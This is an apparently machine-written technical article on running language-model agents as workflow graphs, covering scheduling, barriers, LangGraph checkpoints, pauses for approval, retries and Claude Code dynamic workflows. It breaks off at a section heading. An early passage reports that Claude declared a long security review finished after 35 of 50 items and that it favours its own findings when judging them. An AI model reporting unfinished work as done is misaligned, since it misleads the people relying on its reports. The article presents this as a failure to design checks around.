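# Orchestrating language-model agents as workflow graphs: parallel work, pausing, retrying and saved state

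## What a workflow graph is and what can interrupt it

When several AI agents work together, agent orchestration determines which agent runs when, what each one receives, and what happens after a failure. Many orchestration programs represent the work as a workflow graph, in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second needs the first one's result. These programs can use the graph to work out which steps may run at the same time and, after an interruption, which steps they still have to run.

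Here, an agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads its instructions and requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or reaches a step limit. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*. A subagent is an agent that another agent or a program starts to do one part of a task. It usually has its own empty context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only its result. The orchestrator is whatever decides which agent runs next, and it may be a model, a graph or a program. Some orchestrators manage three agents, while the work behind OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had about 10,000 running at once.

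### Why people split the work

Everything an agent reads stays in its context window, so a long task gradually fills the window with old files and abandoned ideas. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (Claude Code is the company's coding agent) notes that this slows responses and raises their cost. Filling the window also seems to make the work worse. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes Claude declaring a long job done partway through, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and gradually losing track of its original instructions as the software repeatedly summarises the conversation to make room. These are observations by engineers, without failure rates, but they fit the reason Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) give for building agents in their survey of the field, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which is that some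 work exceeds what a single model call can hold, do reliably or has permission to do.

Splitting a task also saves time, because independent parts can run side by side, and it lets an agent that did not do the work check it. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them, and Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a rule that a model should never judge its own output. A second copy of the same model may well share the first one's blind spots, and partly for this reason Roitman suggests using a different and often stronger model as the checker.

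In 2025 Anthropic said its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge for them. Anthropic added that tasks with many dependencies between agents were a poor fit for these systems.

### A code review as a graph

Suppose a programmer has changed three files, A, B and C, and wants agents to review the changes. One agent lists the changed files, which takes 2 minutes. A different reviewer then reads each file and writes down possible faults, which takes 4 minutes for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. A separate agent checks each reviewer's findings, which takes 8 minutes for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. The check for A takes longest because its reviewer raised many doubtful points. A last agent spends 2 minutes turning the confirmed findings into a report.

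The eight steps are the graph's nodes, and the arrows between them are its edges. There are nine edges: three from the list to the reviews, one from each review to its check, and three from the checks to the report. The edges have a direction, and no path along them leads back to its start, so this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

How long the review takes depends on how the orchestrator schedules the steps in the graph. The table gives the minute each step starts and ends under three schedules.

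| Step | Length | One after another | Barriers between phases | Each file moves on when ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files | 2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Review A | 4 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| Review B | 6 | 6–12 | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| Review C | 10 | 12–22 | 2–12 | 2–12 |
| Check A | 8 | 22–30 | 12–20 | 6–14 |
| Check B | 3 | 30–33 | 12–15 | 8–11 |
| Check C | 2 | 33–35 | 12–14 | 12–14 |
| Report | 2 | 35–37 | 20–22 | 14–16 |

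The steps take 37 minutes when run one after another. The middle schedule takes 22 minutes by grouping them into phases. All the steps in a phase must finish before the next phase starts, and the waiting point between two phases is called a barrier. File A's findings are ready at minute 6 but wait until minute 12 because reviewer C is still reading. If each file moves on as soon as it is ready, the whole review takes 16 minutes.

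The last figure comes from the critical path, which *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the longest path through the graph measured in execution time. If t(o) is the time that step o takes, the total time is

T = max over all paths p of Σ t(o), summed over the steps o on p.

The path through file A takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 16 minutes, the path through C takes 2 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 16, and the path through B takes 13. Because A and C tie, a faster reviewer for C would not shorten the workflow unless check A also became faster. B could run up to 3 minutes longer without delaying the finish. Cost adds up over every step, whether or not the step is on the critical path, so it covers the same 37 minutes of agent work in all three schedules.

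The formula also accounts for the 22 minutes. A barrier makes every check wait for every review, so the graph has nine edges between reviews and checks instead of three. The longest path then runs from the list through review C and check A to the report, which takes 2 + 10 + 8 + 2 = 22 minutes. Check A doesn't need the result of review C and waits for it only because of the barrier.

Real agents do not take the same time on every run, which makes barriers somewhat worse than the example suggests. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the expected length of a parallel stage as the slowest agent's time in each run, averaged over runs. This is at least as long as the average time of the agent that is slowest on average. The more agents a barrier waits for, the more likely it is that one of them will be unusually slow.

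Still, some steps need the results of all the steps before them. The report is one. Another would be a step that removes duplicates, so that if reviewers A and B both complained about the same shared function, the team would check it only once. *SquidAgent* (2026) is a system that sorts subtasks into layers, so that each subtask depends only on earlier layers. It also estimates, for each layer, the effort of reconciling parallel outputs that differ in terminology or interfaces. Its scheduler can then run a layer's tasks one by one even though the graph would allow them to run together.

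### Conditions and loops

If the checker can reject reviewer A's findings and send the file back for another review, the graph needs a conditional edge, an arrow that the orchestrator follows only if a test on the results so far has a particular outcome. Roitman describes it as a function that takes the run's current state and returns the name of the next node. Because this arrow leads from a check back to a review, the graph now contains a loop and is no longer a DAG.

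People in the field often call workflow graphs "DAGs" even when the graphs contain loops. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, discusses the popular framework LangGraph under the heading of DAG-based orchestration, although LangGraph allows loops. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a short LangGraph program in which a verifying step always hands control back to the analysing step before it. LangGraph compiles the program, which then never ends. The pattern comes from a real incident in which looping agents ran up a bill of $47,000 on a run that should have cost no more than $50.

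A loop therefore needs a way to stop, usually a counter in the saved state with a maximum number of rounds. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, prevents endless loops by using only DAGs. Its library lets a developer mark a block of steps to repeat up to a fixed number of times, then runs the block as a finite graph. If file A were allowed three rounds of review, the graph would contain three review-and-check pairs in a row, and the later pairs would stay idle if the first one passed. Either way, repetition makes the critical path hard to know in advance. If file A goes through review twice, its path takes 28 minutes instead of 16.

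### Where the plan lives

A model can plan a code review turn by turn, or the plan can be written as a fixed graph or a program. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main difference between Claude Code's ways of running many agents is what holds the plan.

If a model holds it, one main agent starts the three reviewers, reads all their results into its context window and decides what to do next. This arrangement is flexible, because the main agent can start a fourth reviewer if reviewer B finds that the real fault lies in a fourth file. But Chen and colleagues point out that an agent organising work by free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition. The graph can be drawn only after the run, from the record of what happened.

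With a fixed graph, a developer lays out the nodes and edges beforehand and an engine follows them. LangGraph works this way, in rounds called super-steps, in which every ready step runs and the engine waits for all of them to finish. When a step fails, *SemaClaw* notes, the graph identifies the step, its inputs and the later steps that it blocked. The developer has to foresee the shape of the graph, but not necessarily the number of workers. Roitman describes graphs in which one node produces a list at run time and the engine starts one worker for each item, so the code review could handle thirty files as easily as three. *SemaClaw* is therefore a little too strict when it gives as a drawback that a graph can express only structures that someone foresaw.

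The plan can also be written as an ordinary program that handles loops, branches and intermediate results and starts agents where it needs them. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes such a script, and the software replays it after a stop. In these scripts, parallel() starts a set of agent tasks and waits for all of them, while pipeline() processes each item in a list separately. The code review takes about 22 minutes with parallel() and about 16 with pipeline().

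Either a developer or a model can write the plan, wherever it is stored. A model wrote the script in the last case. In *SquidAgent*, a model creates the graph at the start and a fixed procedure then executes it. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) distinguishes fixed templates from graphs that a system generates or edits for each run. Arunkumar and colleagues see the field moving towards explicit steps that developers specify, with models making the local decisions, because such workflows are easier to debug, save and submit for human approval.

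Where the plan is kept affects how a system can recover when something goes wrong. A graph engine can save its position as the name of a node. A running program's position is a line of code together with the value of every variable, and most programming languages have no simple way to write that to disk, so systems that keep the plan in a program tend to run it again from the top and fill in the results they already have. If the plan exists only in a model's conversation, the software can save the conversation, but the model may choose differently when it resumes.

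### Three layers of state

State is everything a run needs to continue, and some of it is in places the graph doesn't show. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for undoing agents' actions, separates the record that the agent software keeps from the environment in which the agent acts, and divides that environment into local and remote parts.

The framework's record holds the messages, the intermediate results and the position in the graph. In the code review, that includes the list of files and the findings of any reviewer who has finished. The next layer is files and processes, such as the copy of the code that a checker modified to see whether a fault is real, or a test server that it left running. The outermost layer is anything that belongs to someone else's system. If a checker posts a confirmed fault as a public comment on the code-hosting site, that comment is an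 external effect.

Most tools for saving state cover only one layer. Guo and colleagues compare framework checkpoints, which save the conversation and the workflow's progress, with checkpoints of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. Restoring a framework checkpoint does not undo changes to a database. Restoring a sandbox checkpoint brings back files and processes but does not undo changes made through remote services. In their example, an agent cleans a database through a remote service and writes a local report of its changes. If the user rolls back the sandbox, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

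The usual remedy for an external effect is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, such as deleting the comment or refunding a payment. It works only if the service offers such an action and someone has saved the information it needs. Guo and colleagues add that the model must be told about a rollback. Otherwise its conversation still describes files and database rows that no longer exist, and it will keep working as if they did.

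### What interrupts a run

Long runs with many agents are likely to hit failures. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* gives the rule that when a workflow needs the output of two parallel agents, the chance that both succeed is the product of their individual chances. The code review needs all eight of its steps, so if each succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole review succeeds only about 66% of the time. Retrying each failed step once would raise this to about 98%. That figure assumes retries fail independently too, but an agent that failed because its instructions were confusing will probably fail again.

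The simplest interruption is a crash, in which the process running the orchestrator dies and loses whatever it kept only in memory. Suppose it crashes at minute 9 of the 16-minute schedule, when the list and reviews A and B are complete, and review C and two of the checks are under way. If the orchestrator saved nothing, the report arrives 16 minutes after the restart. If it saved every finished result, 12 minutes of agent work survive, but review C has to start over and the report still arrives 14 minutes after the restart. Saving finished steps avoids paying for them again, but it saves much less time if a long step was in progress. If the crash comes at minute 15, when only the report is unfinished, saved results let the report arrive 2 minutes after the restart instead of 16.

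Model providers set rate limits, which cap a customer's use over a period, and agents running in parallel tend to hit them together. The work itself is fine, so waiting makes more sense than failing. Under certain conditions, Claude Code now pauses the affected agents and starts no new ones until the limit resets.

A stalled model is harder to recognise, because an agent that has silently stopped looks the same from outside as one that is thinking for a long time. Orchestrators therefore use a time limit. When an agent in Claude Code exceeds it, the software restarts the agent from the same prompt, without the transcript of the first attempt. Any files the first attempt changed stay changed, so the new agent may find half-edited code without knowing why.

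Some wrong output is easy to catch. If the report needs each finding as a file name, a line number and a description, a program can reject anything else and request the finding again. But a correctly formatted finding about a fault that doesn't exist will pass this test, which is why the workflow has the checking agents.

People also interrupt runs on purpose, usually to approve something before it happens. *SemaClaw* calls such pauses straightforward in a graph framework because the shared state fully captures the run. That seems true of the framework's record but less true of the other layers. If the programmer doesn't approve the report until the next morning, a colleague may have rewritten file A overnight, and the saved findings would then describe code that no longer exists.

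The workflow may also change while a run is stopped. If a developer corrects a mistake in the reviewers' instructions and then resumes the run, the saved position may point to a node that no longer exists, or the saved results may come from instructions that the new version no longer uses.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of a workflow's state, from which a run can continue. An event history, or journal, is a saved list of completed steps and their results. Retrying means running a failed step again, and resuming means continuing an interrupted run without starting over. Replaying means running the workflow again from its start or from a checkpoint, reusing recorded results where they exist. Durable execution engines rebuild a crashed program from its event history in this way.

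Even with a checkpoint or journal, an orchestrator can crash after a step has acted but before the step is saved as complete. If the agent checking file A posts its comment just before such a crash, the resumed orchestrator finds no result for check A, runs the check again and posts a second comment. In LangGraph, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), the steps after the chosen checkpoint run again, including their tool calls. Repeating an action is harmless if it is idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking a file as reviewed is idempotent, but posting a comment or sending a payment ordinarily is not. A model's answer can also vary between runs, so the two comments may disagree about the file's faults.

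## LangGraph: a graph drawn by the developer and saved after every step

The company LangChain maintains LangGraph for Python and JavaScript. The developer writes the prompts, tools and steps, and LangGraph manages the shared state, saves it and handles routing between steps. Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, recommend it for work that has to pause for a person, branch on explicit conditions or repair its own failures. They advise against it for a single prompt or tool call, where a graph only adds things to learn. Their guide gives worked examples but no measurements.

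### State, nodes, edges and reducers

The developer first lists the fields of the shared state. Nodes are ordinary functions that read the state, do some work (such as running an agent) and return new values for some of its fields. Edges determine which node runs next. A Python version of the code review could look like this, leaving out the functions that run the agents:

```python
class ReviewState(TypedDict):
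    files: list[str]
    findings: Annotated[list[dict], operator.add]
    confirmed: Annotated[list[dict], operator.add]
    report: str

builder = StateGraph(ReviewState)
builder.add_node("list_files", list_files)
builder.add_node("write_report", write_report)
for f in ["a", "b", "c"]:
    builder.add_node(f"review_{f}", reviewers[f])
    builder.add_node(f"check_{f}", checkers[f])
    builder.add_edge("list_files", f"review_{f}")
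    builder.add_edge(f"review_{f}", f"check_{f}")
    builder.add_edge(f"check_{f}", "write_report")
builder.add_edge(START, "list_files")
builder.add_edge("write_report", END)
graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=saver)
```

The loop adds nine edges, and two more edges mark where the run starts and ends. The last line checks the graph's structure and attaches a checkpointer, which saves the state.

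The two fields marked operator.add have a reducer, a rule for merging a node's update into the existing value. By default, an update replaces the old value. That works for the report, which only one node writes, but all three checkers return confirmed findings in the same round. Without a reducer, LangGraph would reject their updates with an error, and LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* lists parallel writes like these as a cause. With operator.add, LangGraph joins the three lists into one. The order of the parts can vary, according to LangChain's *How to create branches for parallel node execution*, so each finding should include its file name and the report step should sort the findings.

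In a loop, a reducer that appends can keep results that should have been replaced. If a checker rejects reviewer A's findings and sends the file back, the second set of findings is added after the rejected ones. Returning an empty list doesn't clear the field, because appending nothing leaves the old list in place. LangChain's *Graph API* describes an explicit Overwrite for this case.

When the number of files varies, a function on an edge can start one reviewer per file by returning a Send object for each file. Each Send object specifies a node and has its own input.

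### Super-steps and where they come from

LangChain divides each super-step, or round, into three phases. The runtime, which executes the graph, first selects the nodes whose inputs changed in the previous round, then runs them in parallel, and finally applies their updates to the state. A node therefore cannot read what another node wrote in the same round. The run ends when no nodes are left to run or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

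The design and the runtime's name come from Pregel, a system Google built for computations on very large graphs, such as the links between web pages. In *Pregel* (Malewicz, Austern and colleagues, 2010), every vertex of the graph runs the same small function in each super-step. A vertex reads the messages other vertices sent it in the previous super-step and sends messages for the next one. This rules out deadlocks and data races (errors where the result depends on which of two parallel operations finishes first). LangGraph keeps that benefit, so reviewer B can never read a half-written list of findings from reviewer A.

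Pregel's barriers added little time because its graphs usually had far more vertices than there were machines, so the system could spread the work evenly and the machines would finish at about the same time. With 800 workers, Pregel found shortest paths through a tree of a billion vertices in 17.3 seconds, barriers included. In the code review, however, reviewers A, B and C need 4, 6 and 10 minutes, and LangGraph cannot give A part of C's reading when A finishes early.

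| Super-step | Nodes | Minutes | Next nodes, as saved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List files | 0–2 | Reviews A, B and C |
| 2 | Reviews A, B and C | 2–12 | Checks A, B and C |
| 3 | Checks A, B and C | 12–20 | Report |
| 4 | Report | 20–22 | None |

This is the 22-minute schedule with barriers between phases, although the developer drew no edge from review C to check A. A small example in LangChain's *Defer node execution* behaves the same way. Nodes B and C run side by side, and the node that follows B appears in the printed output only after C has finished.

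A developer can save the 6 minutes by putting each file's review and check in a single node. The list is still ready at minute 2. The three combined nodes take 12, 9 and 12 minutes, so the second super-step ends at minute 14 and the report is ready at minute 16. The barrier now comes only before the report, which needs all the results anyway.

But a node is also the unit that LangGraph saves and retries. If check A fails at minute 13, a combined node starts again with review A and repeats those 4 minutes of work. To avoid this, the developer can wrap each agent call in a task, a piece of work inside a node whose result LangGraph saves as soon as it finishes. When the node runs again, it skips finished tasks. It has to call its tasks in the same order every time, or LangGraph may match a saved result to the wrong call.

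The developer could also make each review and its check a subgraph, a smaller graph that runs as one node of the larger one. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* explains that a subgraph goes through its own super-steps while the parent graph waits for it to finish. Check A can then start as soon as review A ends.

Atomic Object also describes a problem with branches of unequal length. Suppose file C contains only documentation and the developer lets it skip the check. Review C then triggers the report in super-step 3, while checks A and B are still running. Those checks trigger it again in super-step 4. The first report contains no confirmed faults, and a programmer might take that to mean the code has none. Marking the report node as deferred makes it wait for all pending work.

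Since version 1.1.4, LangGraph stops a run after 10,007 super-steps unless the developer sets another limit. If checker A kept rejecting reviewer A's work, and each round took two super-steps and 12 minutes, the loop would run for about six weeks under the default limit before LangGraph stopped it.

### What LangGraph saves

With a checkpointer attached, LangGraph saves a snapshot of the state, called a checkpoint, after every super-step. The developer gives each piece of work a thread_id, such as the number of the code change, and the checkpointer stores all checkpoints for that work under that ID. Each checkpoint holds the value of every field, the names of the next nodes to run, the super-step number, the time and a pointer to the previous checkpoint. In LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a graph of two nodes in a row produces four checkpoints: one before the input enters the state, one after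 it and one after each node. The code review produces six by the same count. The checkpoint from minute 12 holds the file list, all the reviewers' findings and the names of the three checks. Like other framework checkpoints, it leaves out files on disk and running processes.

By default, LangGraph writes the full value of each field at every checkpoint, so a long conversation takes up a lot of space. If an agent adds one message per super-step for 1,000 super-steps, the checkpointer stores 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 copies of messages. DeltaChannel, a newer option still in beta, stores only the additions and rebuilds the list when something reads it. LangChain warns that its in-memory checkpointer loses everything when the process restarts, and recommends a database such as PostgreSQL for production.

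To continue unfinished work in Python, the programmer calls the graph with the same thread_id and None as its input. Calling it with the same thread_id and new input starts a new run from the old state. If the programmer reviews a second change under the first one's thread_id, LangGraph replaces the file list but appends the new confirmed faults to the old ones, so the second report would include faults from the first change.

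### When one reviewer fails

If any node in a super-step raises an error, LangGraph applies none of that super-step's updates to the state. To avoid losing the work of the other nodes, the checkpointer also saves each node's result when the node finishes. LangChain calls these saved results pending writes. Suppose reviewer B stalls and fails at minute 13, after A and C have finished. When the programmer resumes the run, LangGraph takes the findings for A and C from the pending writes and reruns only B. The report arrives 16 minutes later, after 6 minutes for B, 8 for the checks and 2 to write the report. This is only 6 minutes faster than starting over, but the programmer doesn't pay again for the 14 minutes of work that A and C did.

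LangChain describes the execution phase as running until every node completes or one fails. If B fails at minute 7, C is still reading and has no result to save, so it would probably have to start again too.

Pregel's designers faced a similar problem when developing a way to recompute only the part of a graph that a crashed machine had held, using saved messages from the machines that survived. Malewicz and colleagues warn that this requires deterministic code, because otherwise the recovery mixes saved messages from the first run with different ones from the second. Language models are not deterministic, yet LangGraph combines old results from A and C with a new one from B. This is safe for the state because updates stay invisible until the super-step ends, so no other node has read anything from B's first attempt. Shared files don't have this protection. If B's first attempt edited a file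 that C then read, C's findings may depend on an edit that B doesn't make the second time.

Developers often want LangGraph to retry a failed node rather than stop the run. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, a retry policy allows three attempts by default, including the first. LangGraph waits about half a second before the second attempt and a second before the third. These retries can get past a dropped connection, but not a rate limit that lasts several minutes, unless the developer sets longer waits.

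The default policy also doesn't retry several kinds of error, including ValueError, which Long and Runkle (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*, regard as almost always a sign of a programming bug. This is less certain with agents, because Python's JSON parser raises a type of ValueError when a model returns badly formatted data. A second attempt may well fix that, but the developer has to add this error to the policy for it to be retried.

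The Python version can also set two time limits on asynchronous nodes, one for the whole attempt and one for time without visible progress. By default, the second limit restarts whenever the model produces more text, which helps distinguish a stalled agent from one that is slowly writing a long answer. When either limit expires, LangGraph discards the attempt's state updates before it retries.

If all attempts fail, an error handler can take over. For reviewer B, it could record that nobody reviewed the file, so that the programmer still receives the findings for A and C along with that note. LangGraph saves the failure, and Long and Runkle explain that if the process crashes while the handler is running, the resumed run starts the handler again instead of the failed node.

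Their main example is a flight booking that reserves a seat, charges a card and issues a ticket. If a step fails permanently, a compensating node undoes the earlier steps in reverse order. Long and Runkle say it should undo the failed step too, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through. Their sample code doesn't do this, because the handler records a failed payment as "FAILED:process_payment" while the compensating node looks for exactly "process_payment". The node would release the seat without refunding the payment.

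### Pausing for a person

To wait for a person, a node calls the function interrupt() with whatever the person needs to see. LangGraph saves the state and can then wait for days. When the person answers, the application calls the graph again with the same thread_id and the answer. The answer becomes the return value of interrupt().

The node does not continue from the line where it stopped. As LangChain explains, interrupt() pauses the run by raising an exception, and on resumption the runtime runs the whole node again from its first line. In this version of the report step, that causes a serious mistake:

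```python
def write_report(state):
    text = ask_model_for_report(state["confirmed"])
    approved = interrupt({"report": text})
    if approved:
        post_comment(text)
    return {"report": text}
```

On the first run, the model writes a report and the programmer reads it. When the programmer approves it the next morning, the node starts again at its first line, and the model writes another report, probably with different wording and perhaps with different judgements. This time interrupt() returns the saved approval without pausing, and the node posts the new report, which the programmer has not seen.

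The usual remedy is to split the node in two. The first node writes the report and returns it, which puts the text in the saved state, and the second asks for approval and posts that text. Pearson and colleagues build their policy-review recipe this way. When a user asks whether a company can fire an employee immediately for expense fraud, one node drafts an answer, another scores the risk and a third pauses for a human reviewer. The draft is saved before the pause, so resuming doesn't change it.

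In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer describes the splitting as ceremony that the runtime requires and asks for a supported way to check whether a node is resuming. Wrapping the model call in a task would also preserve the first report.

A node can call interrupt() more than once, and LangGraph matches the saved answers to the calls by their position. Suppose a node asks the programmer about doubtful findings one by one, and a model chooses which ones. When the node restarts, the model may choose a different first finding. LangGraph then treats the programmer's "yes" to the old question as the answer to the new one. LangChain therefore tells developers to keep the calls in the same order on every run.

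LangChain also advises putting actions that are not idempotent after the pause, preferably in their own node, and having the node reread outside information after a long pause before it acts. In the code review, rereading file A would show whether a colleague had rewritten it overnight. A crash could still lead to a duplicate comment even when the comment is posted after the pause, so the code should also check for an existing comment before posting.

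### Three durability modes

Writing a snapshot takes time, and the developer can choose how long the run waits for it by setting what LangChain calls a durability mode. The table shows what happens in the Python version if the process crashes at minute 13 of the 22-minute schedule, when the reviews are complete and the checks have just begun.

| Mode | When LangGraph saves | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
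| exit | When the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses for a person | Nothing remains, and the report takes another 22 minutes |
| async | While the next super-step runs | The reviews almost certainly survive, and the report takes 10 minutes |
| sync | Before the next super-step starts | The reviews survive, and the report takes 10 minutes |

The choice between async and sync matters only if the process dies just after minute 12, before the new snapshot reaches the database. The run would then fall back to the snapshot from minute 2. The pending writes for A and B, which finished several minutes earlier, should still be there.

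LangChain presents `exit` as the fastest mode for long runs, and the speed can matter for a graph with thousands of quick steps. When each step is an agent that works for minutes, a database write of a few milliseconds makes no noticeable difference, so `sync` seems the better choice.

The "sync" setting works differently in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. In Python, the engine saves before the next step starts, according to LangChain's reference page *Durability*. In JavaScript, according to LangChain, sync lets later steps go ahead and waits for outstanding writes only at the end of the run. A crash can therefore lose recent checkpoints, as it can under async. The only extra protection over async is that the run doesn't return until everything is saved. A team that moved its code review from Python to JavaScript could keep the same setting and lose Python's guarantee without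 noticing.

The process can also crash before LangGraph has saved anything for a new thread. In Python's sync mode, LangGraph saves the input before the first of the developer's nodes runs. In Python's async mode, and in JavaScript's sync and async modes, the first node can start before anything reaches the database. In exit mode, nothing is saved until the run ends or pauses. After a crash before the first save, trying to resume the thread raises an error, and the program can't tell the lost request from one that never arrived, even if the first node has already posted a comment saying that the review is under way. LangChain recommends recording each request in a separate database before starting the graph.

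### Going back to an older checkpoint

Because LangGraph keeps every snapshot, a developer can also restart from an earlier one. LangChain calls this replay, but unlike replay in a durable execution engine, it reuses only the results from before the chosen snapshot. Later model calls and pauses for approval happen again, and LangChain's *Use time travel* notes that the new results may differ.

If the programmer thinks checker A was too lenient and replays from the snapshot at minute 12, all three checks run again, which takes 13 minutes of agent work. Checkers B and C may also reach different verdicts, even though nobody questioned their first ones. The developer can also fork from the same snapshot by editing the state and continuing from the edited copy, leaving the original history unchanged. Edits go through the reducers, so adding a finding is easy, but removing one needs an explicit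 overwrite.

Replaying from a checkpoint keeps the state consistent because every step after the checkpoint runs again. Replay does not undo changes made outside the graph, and *Safe to Resume?* tested what agents do next in 1,735 restored runs.

By default, replay cannot start in the middle of a subgraph. If each file's review and check form a subgraph, the parent graph saves one checkpoint for the pair, so repeating check A means repeating review A too. Giving the subgraph its own checkpointer allows replay to start between its steps.

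### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework, an open-source framework for building agents, uses almost the same design. Its nodes are called executors, its graphs also run in super-steps, and it can save a checkpoint at the end of each one. According to Microsoft, a checkpoint contains the state of the executors, the messages waiting for the next super-step, any unanswered requests and the shared state. A developer can resume a run on the same workflow object or load the checkpoint into a new one, for example on another machine.

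An executor that keeps its own variables must define one function to save them in the checkpoint and another to load them again. For example, if an executor collects findings in a list without defining these functions, the list will be empty after a resume.

Microsoft describes saving checkpoints only at the end of a super-step, after every executor has finished, and mentions no equivalent of pending writes. If reviewer B failed in this framework, the last checkpoint would be from minute 2, so all three reviews would presumably run again. That would take 20 minutes of agent work, compared with 6 in LangGraph.

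The frameworks also differ in how they handle an edited graph. Microsoft's checkpoint page doesn't mention it, but each checkpoint in the Python version includes a hash of the graph's shape, a short fingerprint that almost any change to the shape would alter. Diagrid's *Still Not Durable*, which argues that checkpoints like these fall short of durable execution, quotes the hash field from Microsoft's code. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an unofficial guide based on version 1.2.2 of the core package, explains that the framework checks the graph against this hash when restoring a run.

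Suppose a run is waiting overnight for the programmer's approval, and a colleague adds a step that removes duplicate findings before the report. In Microsoft's framework, the saved run should fail the check because the fingerprint no longer matches. The team would need to keep the old version of the graph until every paused run has finished, or restart those runs.

LangGraph makes no such comparison. It combines the saved state with whatever graph the program now contains, and LangChain lets developers add nodes and change edges while a run is paused. The resume fails only if someone has renamed or removed the node the run is about to enter. This is convenient, but a run can follow parts of two different versions. If the colleague adds a security check at a point the paused run has already passed, the run finishes without the check and without any warning.

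Renaming a field of the state is riskier because LangGraph drops the value saved under the old name. If someone renames the list of confirmed faults while the run is paused just before the report, the report step gets an empty list and may wrongly report that the code has no faults. Neither framework's comparison of nodes would detect a change to a node's instructions, such as a stricter prompt for the checkers. To detect that, a team has to store a version number in the state and compare it when the run resumes.

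## Claude Code dynamic workflows: a script the model writes, replayed after a stop

Anthropic released dynamic workflows for Claude Code in late May 2026. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language instead of drawing a graph, and Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts the agents. Separate software called the runtime executes the program in the background, and the programmer can keep talking to Claude while it runs. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the feature suits tasks that need more agents than one conversation can coordinate, such as a 500-file migration.

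The script keeps intermediate results in its own variables. When reviewer A finishes, the script puts the stored findings into checker A's prompt. Claude's context window receives only what the script returns at the end. Vonk (2026) notes in *Dynamic workflows* that each agent sees only the prompt the script gives it. If the script leaves the findings out of a checker's prompt, the checker has no other way to get them.

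### The code review as a script

The function agent() starts one subagent with a prompt and returns its answer. A script for the code review could combine it with pipeline(), so that each file moves on when ready:

```javascript
export const meta = {
  name: 'review-change',
  description: 'Review each changed file, check the findings, write a report',
}

const fileList = {
  type: 'object', required: ['files'],
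  properties: { files: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } },
}
const findingList = {
  type: 'object', required: ['findings'],
  properties: { findings: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } },
}

phase('List')
const found = await agent('List the files changed on this branch.',
  { schema: fileList })

phase('Review and check')
const results = await pipeline(found.files, async file => {
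  const review = await agent(`Review ${file} for faults.`,
    { label: `review ${file}`, schema: findingList })
  return review && agent(
    `Try to refute these findings about ${file} and return the ones
     that hold: ${JSON.stringify(review.findings)}`,
    { label: `check ${file}`, schema: findingList })
})

phase('Report')
const summary = found.files.map((file, i) =>
  ({ file, result: results[i] ?? 'not reviewed' }))
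return await agent(`Write a report from these results, and name every file
  marked as not reviewed: ${JSON.stringify(summary)}`)
```

The pipeline runs two agents for each file, one after the other, so with three files the script follows the 16-minute schedule.

The two objects near the top are schemas, which describe the form an answer must have. An agent with a schema returns structured data instead of prose, so the program can read the file names as a list. If the answer doesn't fit the schema after five attempts, the call fails. Claude Code also checks the schema for contradictions before it starts the agent. For example, it rejects a schema that both requires and forbids the same field.

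Calling phase() puts a title above the agents that follow it in the progress view. Unlike a phase in a schedule, it doesn't create a barrier. The report waits for the checks because the script awaits pipeline().

The script starts eight agents for three files and would start 62 for thirty. By default, Claude Code runs up to 16 agents at once. A run can start up to 1,000 agents, so this script could handle at most 499 files. Claude Code shows a warning once a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. A programmer who wants a firm limit can include a token budget in the request.

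Starting similar agents together can also save money. Reviewers A, B and C have the same model, tools and schema, so their requests begin with the same text, which the model provider can cache. Claude Code holds B and C back until A's first response begins, or for five seconds at most. The provider can then read the shared text from its cache for B and C instead of processing it again at full price.

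### The graph inside the program

Running the script produces the same graph as before, although the script doesn't list the nodes and edges. Each call to agent() adds a node. An edge appears when one agent's answer goes into a later agent's prompt, such as when a reviewer's findings are included in the checker's instructions. An edge also appears when the program waits for an answer that the next agent doesn't use, which is how parallel() creates a barrier. A conditional edge is an "if" statement, and a loop that sends a rejected file back for review is a "for" loop with a maximum number of rounds.

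The size of the graph is unknown until an agent returns the file list. The quality of the graph depends on the model that wrote the script. If Claude uses parallel() where pipeline() would do, the code review takes 6 minutes longer, even if every agent does its job well. Researchers have begun to train models specifically to write such programs.

To the runtime, the program is a series of agent() calls, each with a finished prompt that doesn't mark which earlier answers went into it. A LangGraph developer declares that check B depends on review B and not on review C, but a JavaScript program contains no such declaration for the runtime to look up. This probably helps explain why Claude Code is cautious about reusing results after a failure.

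### What the programmer approves

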